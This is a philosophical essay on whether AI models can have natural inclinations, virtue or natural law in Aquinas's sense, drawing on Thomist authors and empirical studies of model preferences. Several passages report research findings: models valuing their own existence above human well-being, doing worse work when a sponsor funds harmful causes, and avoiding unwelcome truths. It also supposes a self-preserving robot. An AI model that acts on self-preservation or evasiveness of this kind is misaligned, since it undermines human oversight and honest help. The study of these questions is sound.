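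The preference for doing nothing isn't clearly a fault, since anyone who thinks it always wrong to kill an innocent person will often refuse to act in such dilemmas. The same reason doesn't justify the habit of saying "no", which people do not share. The models are therefore unlikely to have learned it from human moral writing, and Cheung and colleagues suggest that it probably comes from the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

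Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices could change when the researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. This casts doubt on the evidence as well as the models, because a study that tries only one wording may be measuring the effect of that wording.

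These failures resemble what Aquinas describes, although passion doesn't cause them. The general principle is sound, but something irrelevant changes the verdict in the particular case. Newer models may be more consistent, and a developer could remove a model's habit of saying "no" much more easily than a person could give up greed.

Noticing what matters is a harder problem. *Discerning What Matters (2025)* compared responses from six models with those of non-philosophers and, separately, with those of professional philosophers. Raters judged whether respondents identified the morally relevant features of a case, weighed them sensibly and recognised when they needed more information. On the standard short dilemmas, the models generally did better than the non-philosophers. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several of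 the models did significantly worse than the non-philosophers. Whoever writes a standard dilemma has already done much of the work of prudence by leaving out what does not matter, but the official with the refuse lorry has to pick out the relevant features without that help.

### What the Vatican says about bodies and judgement

The Vatican's note *Antiqua et nova* (2025) draws on Aquinas to explain why AI falls short of human intelligence. It describes the human person as a unity of body and soul, whose spirit does not normally know anything without the body. Human intelligence grows through "lived experiences in the flesh", such as sensory input, emotional responses and social interactions. AI has no body and learns from large datasets, which include records of human experience. The note adds that people can learn much from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and that no device working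 only with data can match such experiences. It also denies that any AI can have genuine empathy, because emotions involve a person's whole relation to the world and the body has a central part in them.

The note's view agrees with Haldane and with much of Maritain, and it fairly describes the gap between a record of grief and grief itself. It is less clear that this gap prevents a machine from knowing what is right. The evidence on moral advice suggests that much moral knowledge survives in the record, and in Aquinas's theology angels know human affairs perfectly well without bodies. A defender of the note could answer that angels get their knowledge from God, while AI gets its knowledge from people. That is a good reason to expect errors in what a machine learns, but it does not show that a machine cannot learn what is right from people.

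The Vatican note's argument about responsibility depends less on the body. It holds that only a human being is truly a moral agent, who acts freely and accepts the consequences, and that only human beings can listen to conscience and discern "with prudence" the good that is possible in a situation. This is close to Aquinas's claim that prudence belongs to someone who wants the right end. An earlier paragraph of the note says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves some room for progress, but the note's account of conscience leaves none. On this view, even if a machine advised the official perfectly about the lorry, the decision and the blame would still be his.

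## Whether trained tendencies can do the work of natural inclinations

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to fill in a tax form and mentions that he has hardly eaten since his wife died. A model trained only to predict text might go straight to the form. A chatbot with further training will probably say something about his wife and ask whether anyone is with him. If it does the same for other grieving people, it has a trained tendency, a stable disposition to respond in certain ways. Anscombe describes a generous person who shrinks from a mean act before he has judged it mean, and she counts his reluctance as a sort of perception. If the chatbot's tendency could play the same part, the chatbot would have something like an inclination of its own to judge by, as well as a record of what human inclinations have produced.

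Most Thomists who have written about AI think this is impossible. Their main reason concerns where the tendency comes from.

### The arrow and the archer

Aquinas thinks that everything that acts tends toward some end. In *Man's Ultimate End*, the question that opens the second part of the *Summa*, he distinguishes two ways of tending toward an end. A human being moves himself toward an end, because he knows it as an end and can choose whether to pursue it. Things without reason tend toward their ends by natural inclination, "as if moved by something else", the way an arrow tends toward the target because an archer aims it. A dog that perceives its dinner knows in a way what it is after, but it cannot grasp the idea of an end or direct its actions by one.

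In *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence*, Aquinas says that the target is the end for the arrow's motion as well as for the archer, and that a thing can tend toward an end whether or not it knows anything. By this measure, a chatbot has ends too.

In question 103, *The government of things in general*, Aquinas distinguishes God's direction of natural things from an archer's direction of an arrow. Creatures receive their nature from God, he says, whereas what natural things receive from human beings in addition to their nature is "somewhat violent". A movement is violent in this technical sense when its source lies outside the thing and the thing's own nature contributes nothing to it. Wood and iron have no tendency to fly across a field, so the arrow drops like any other heavy object once the archer's push is spent. Barnes, in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*,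 describes Aquinas as balancing two principles that seem opposed. Natures work toward their ends through principles of their own, yet things without knowledge need direction from outside. God directs a stone by giving it a nature that inclines it to fall, so the inclination is the stone's own.

A trained tendency looks like something humans have added. Developers instil it for their own purposes, and the chips that run the model have no natural tendency to comfort widowers. But the model is not exactly like the arrow. The archer has to overcome the arrow's tendency to fall, whereas a model's weights start out random, so its first training does not work against any earlier tendency. Someone could therefore say that training gives the model the only nature it has. That makes sense only if a model is the kind of thing that can have a nature.

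### Artifacts and substances

For Aristotle, whom Aquinas follows here, a substance such as a dog exists in its own right and has a single form that makes it what it is. A maker produces an artifact by arranging existing substances without changing what they are. In *AI Has No Soul*, published in the National Catholic Register, Michael Augros of Thomas Aquinas College gives the example of a statue. Bronze stays bronze whether or not anyone casts it into a statue, whereas a soul makes a living body the kind of thing it is. Augros thinks an AI system's architecture is like the statue's shape. He says the same of computers that might one day have living neurons for parts, because engineers would still have imposed the arrangement on the cells.

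If this is right, a model has no nature beyond the natures of its parts, and so no natural inclinations beyond theirs. Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, calls AI systems sophisticated aggregates of parts and classes their goal-directedness as "teleonomy", a biologists' term for behaviour directed by a program. He considers whether the dispositions a system develops during learning might be rudimentary ends of its own, and concludes that they still depend on purposes the engineers introduced.

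The term "teleonomy" does not help Tabaczek much. He cites the biologist Ernst Mayr for it, who applied it to living things and wrote that an organism acting on its genetic code is no more and no less purposive than a programmed computer. To distinguish organisms from computers, Tabaczek has to rely on the claim that an organism is one substance and a computer is not.

The distinction between natural and imposed tendencies matters for knowledge because, for a Thomist, God guarantees the reliability of only the natural ones. An archer can choose the wrong target, or choose the right one and miss. Developers can likewise want a model to keep users talking when it ought to help them, or want it to be honest and mistakenly reward it for sounding honest. An imposed tendency may still be reliable, but someone who trusts natural inclinations because they come from God has to judge an imposed one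 by its results.

The guarantee applies to natures, and God's government of all things does not extend it to machines. Aquinas holds that nothing escapes that government, and Matchulat allows that God may work through evolution, so presumably God could also work through engineers. But on Aquinas's view, God's government also covers instruments of torture, and nobody infers that their purpose is sound. Developers' decisions, like any human decisions, can be bad.

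### The Thomist case against virtuous machines

Aquinas's chaste man judges by a virtue, and a machine without a nature might still acquire something like one. Tabaczek first defines a virtue thinly, as a stable and reliable disposition that makes an agent better at using one of its powers. A program that corrects text from a dictionary, and then learns to handle words the dictionary lacks, might meet this definition. His full definition requires much more, since moral virtue involves emotions and prudence requires at least an intuitive grasp of human nature and its ends. He concludes that no machine can have properly human virtues, because these depend on a human soul, but he allows for "machine" prudence. His example is a medical system that chooses treatments based on information about a particular patient and the conditions of that person's flourishing.

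This conclusion follows largely from defining virtue by human nature. Tabaczek sets angels aside, although Aquinas ascribes some virtues to them, and Tabaczek grants that even AI might have appetite in Aquinas's wide sense. His argument is a good reason to deny that a machine could be chaste in the way people are, but it leaves open whether machine prudence could yield knowledge of what is good for the patient.

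In *How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?* (2024), the theologian Ximian Xu examines Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers's proposal for a "Socratic" moral advisor, a program that would question people and leave the decisions to them. The advisor might point out that two of a person's beliefs conflict, or that he is in no state to make an important decision. Xu gives three reasons why it would not be virtuous in the way people are. Virtue belongs to the rational soul, which the advisor lacks. Virtue is ultimately directed toward God, whereas the advisor's purposes come from its designers. And God gives people faith, hope and charity, which nobody can build out of measurable quantities. Xu concludes that the advisor could have only "delegated virtues", meaning that its questions would serve virtue because people had designed them to.

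The third reason matters least here, because Aquinas thinks people can know the basic precepts of natural law without faith. But Xu also says that virtue has not become second nature to the advisor, so nothing disposes it to act well across different circumstances and times. This is partly a question of fact, since researchers can test whether a trained tendency holds up in unfamiliar circumstances.

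Pakaluk went further in a talk to the Pontifical Academy of St Thomas Aquinas in June 2026. In *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he says that AI has "no *telos* by nature" (*telos* is Greek for "end") and that its makers have given it only the operational goal of predicting the next token (a word or piece of one), not truth as an end. He contrasts AI with Thrasymachus in Plato's *Republic*, who turns red when Socrates refutes him. For Pakaluk, truth is the good of the intellect, so a person who embraces a contradiction has let an evil into himself and has reason to be ashamed. An AI will assert a contradiction if a prompt leads it to, which he takes to show that nothing makes it avoid one.

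That last point proves little, because people also state contradictions when they have a reason to. In his talk, Pakaluk writes out a contradiction about snow as an example to discuss. His account of the goal fits only the first stage of training. In later stages, developers reward answers for other qualities, usually including accuracy, so they seem to aim the model at truth as the archer aims the arrow. Pakaluk could reply that they reward whatever the raters take to be true, which is a different target. His claim that AI has no end by nature does not depend on this, since it follows from treating a model as an artifact.

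### Upbringing and second nature

People also have to learn to be generous. Parents praise a child when he shares and scold him when he grabs, and after some years he shares without thinking. His generosity came from other people, yet for Aquinas it is a second nature by which he can judge rightly. Being instilled by others therefore cannot disqualify a tendency as a source of knowledge.

A Thomist can answer that parents build on inclinations the child already has. Matchulat cites Aquinas's statement that natural inclinations are the principles of all later inclinations. A child wants company and his parents' approval, and generosity develops these wants, whereas developers start with a model whose parameters are random numbers.

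Shaping a model's character differs from raising a child, but less than it may seem, because developers also have something to build on. The model has already learned from human writing how bereaved people express themselves and what their friends say to them, and later training strengthens some of these patterns and weakens others. The patterns come at second hand from human inclinations. But the writing contains cruelty as well as kindness. Aquinas would say that in a child, kindness completes a tendency that was already there and cruelty spoils it. Before its character is trained, the model has no end of its own that would make one a better development than the other.

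The child can also make the tendency his own. At fifteen he may ask why he should share, and decide that his parents were right or that they let other people take advantage of them. Unlike the arrow, he then moves himself toward an end. A model can produce criticisms of its own training, but its developers usually decide whether those criticisms change anything.

An imposed tendency may still track human goods, and Matchulat holds that a reliable source can justify a belief. Reliability alone is not enough for knowledge, since a smoke alarm responds reliably to fire without knowing that anything is burning. Unlike the alarm, the chatbot can explain why it is bad for the widower not to eat, and it can withdraw its advice if he says he is fasting for a blood test. If a reliable tendency led to judgements like these, someone who accepted Matchulat's standard without requiring a divine source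 would have little reason to deny that they were knowledge.

The remaining question is how reliable trained tendencies are. People find it hard to tell their own sound inclinations from corrupted ones, but researchers can test a model's tendencies by giving it the same case a thousand times with small changes.

### Tests of trained preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether models have consistent preferences. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between two of them. They then looked for cycles, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random preferences would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes. In the largest models the rate fell below 1 per cent. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge as models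 grow, and they found some of the values shocking. In some cases models valued their own existence more than human well-being.

A miser's preferences can be consistent without being good. A model's answers about its preferences may also be orderly without influencing what it does, just as a waiter can rank dishes by popularity without wanting any of them.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested for such an influence. They first confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings of outcomes, which predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that stood either high or low in that model's ranking. Other models, judging blind, preferred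 the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The models could do better work, because when the researchers simply urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time.

The models did respond to one kind of outcome, the sponsor funding something harmful. In those cases, their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work they produced when the prompt named no sponsor. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Even the translations were worse, although translating a text has nothing to do with the cause. This resembles an inclination in Aquinas's sense, which can affect what a thing does without anyone noticing it. Alternatively, a disturbing prompt may just make the writing worse.

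Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again chose more consistently. A model would typically pick its favourite kind of question over its least favourite about 97 per cent of the time. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was dull, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They favoured questions from people in distress. All 20 avoided questions that asked for an ethical judgement and questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome.

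We would hope that the chatbot answering the widower has the preference for people in distress. The dislike of unwelcome truths gives Pakaluk some support, because a model that avoids questions with unwelcome answers seems to aim at approval at least as much as at truth. A prudent friend would sometimes have to answer those questions. Wang and colleagues think that training aims do not explain many of the preferences, since developers often reward models for doing dull work. If so, developers do not fully control what a model is inclined toward.

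*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that the preferences models revealed in their choices described their later actions much better than the preferences they stated, so a model's own account of what it values is weak evidence. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items and found that no single set of values could reproduce the answers. Because they studied models' estimates of other people's preferences, their result does not contradict that of Mazeika and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's answers are always consistent.

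These studies measured tendencies that models already had, whereas *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared ways of training them into older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct to almost nothing in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Stories about AIs that behave well also helped as training material, as did documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

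Aquinas thinks people acquire virtues mainly by practising the right acts. In this experiment, the models learned something narrow from practice on particular cases, but what they learned from advising other people carried over to their own conduct. The models were more like Aquinas's student of moral science than his chaste man, except that studying also improved their behaviour.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is less hopeful. It says that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Such a tendency is not yet second nature, just as we would doubt a man's generosity if he showed it only when dining with friends. There are exceptions.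 Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to reflect the values of a citizens' assembly and found that its political bias also fell in new scenarios. On the whole, though, the evidence favours Xu's view that virtue has not become second nature to these systems, while leaving open whether it could.

### What behaviour can show about knowledge

If developers solved this problem, the chatbot would reliably notice grief and hunger in every sort of conversation. That would show that it tends to respond to certain human goods, but not that its judgements come from this tendency. It might tell the widower to eat because its tendency leads it to treat his hunger as important, or because it learned from human writing that bereaved people should eat.

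To try to separate these explanations, researchers could train a model to respond to a certain kind of need without giving it any verdicts about that need, then test whether it judged unfamiliar cases better than before. An improvement would suggest that the tendency was helping the judgement, as Matchulat thinks natural inclinations do by directing attention. None of the studies above did this. Kutasov and colleagues did the reverse, training on advice and testing conduct.

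Tabaczek discusses the philosopher Robert Audi's distinction between acting in accordance with a virtue and acting from it. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because his customers count it acts only in accordance with honesty. To act from honesty, he must choose the honest act for its own sake and from a settled character. We judge a person's character by how he acts when circumstances change and nobody is checking, and researchers can collect similar evidence about a model. It is much harder to observe whether anyone chooses an act for its own sake.

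Behaviour also cannot settle whether a model experiences anything. Wang and colleagues avoid the issue by defining a preference as a disposition to choose. Maritain had to address it, because his theory relies on tendencies that a person experiences. Aquinas's theory does not, so a lack of feeling would not by itself prevent a machine's tendency from playing the role of a natural inclination. Aquinas's followers object instead that the tendency is not natural.

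### Whether natural law could bind an AI

Whether an AI can know the law of human nature is a separate question from whether it has a nature that gives it a law of its own. An AI might know, as a guardian angel does, that parents ought to feed their children, and how much of the law it knew would depend partly on how reliable its training was. But even if it knew every precept perfectly, the precepts would not necessarily bind it.

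In question 103 Aquinas says that God governs by precepts and prohibitions only creatures that have dominion over their own actions. God governs irrational creatures, which "do not act but are acted upon", in another way. If Tabaczek and Augros are right, an AI is further from natural law than an ox is, because both lack dominion over their acts but the AI also lacks a nature of its own.

The answer changes for anyone who thinks a machine could really understand things. Aquinas argues that every intellect has a will, so someone who accepted his argument would have to grant such a machine a will and a nature that tends toward good, and some law would then apply to it. The machine would presumably share the first precept, that good is to be done and evil avoided, and the inclination to know the truth, but it would have no precept about eating or raising children of its own.

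The rest of its law is hard to work out, because nobody knows what would complete a thing of that kind. Its makers' purpose doesn't settle what its duties are, even if fulfilling that purpose might be what completes it. A good knife is one that cuts well, but a knife has no duty to cut. If a maker's purpose did create duties, a model trained to defraud people would have a duty to defraud them.

The rules that developers write for a model are therefore not its natural law, even when they have the same content as natural law. Natural law forbids developers to deceive grieving people, because developers are human beings who have to live with others. They can break that precept by using a model to deceive, as an archer can commit murder with an arrow.

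A robot that watched its battery, avoided falls and replaced its own worn joints might seem to come closer to having a nature. It would have something like the inclination to self-preservation, the most widely shared of Aquinas's inclinations, and a use for ideas such as damage and need. If it could also reason, Grisez and Finnis might allow that it had some of the experience from which people grasp the good of life. This would give it little help with friendship or the care of children. A tendency to preserve itself could also conflict with people's good, and the models that valued their own existence above human well-being give reason to worry about this.

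Augros would still call the robot an artifact, since engineers would have imposed its organisation from outside. This is harder to defend for the robot than for the statue, because bronze does nothing to keep its shape, whereas the robot, like a plant, replaces its parts and stays the same kind of thing. Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson judge a living thing by the characteristic way its kind lives, and their approach might eventually apply to robots. If such robots built their own successors over many generations, we might be able to say how robots of that kind live and what they need. A robot that neglected its joints would then be defective by the standard of its kind, whatever its first designers had wanted. It would have a good of its own, as a dog does, but would have a natural law in Aquinas's strict sense only if it could also understand that good and choose whether to pursue it.
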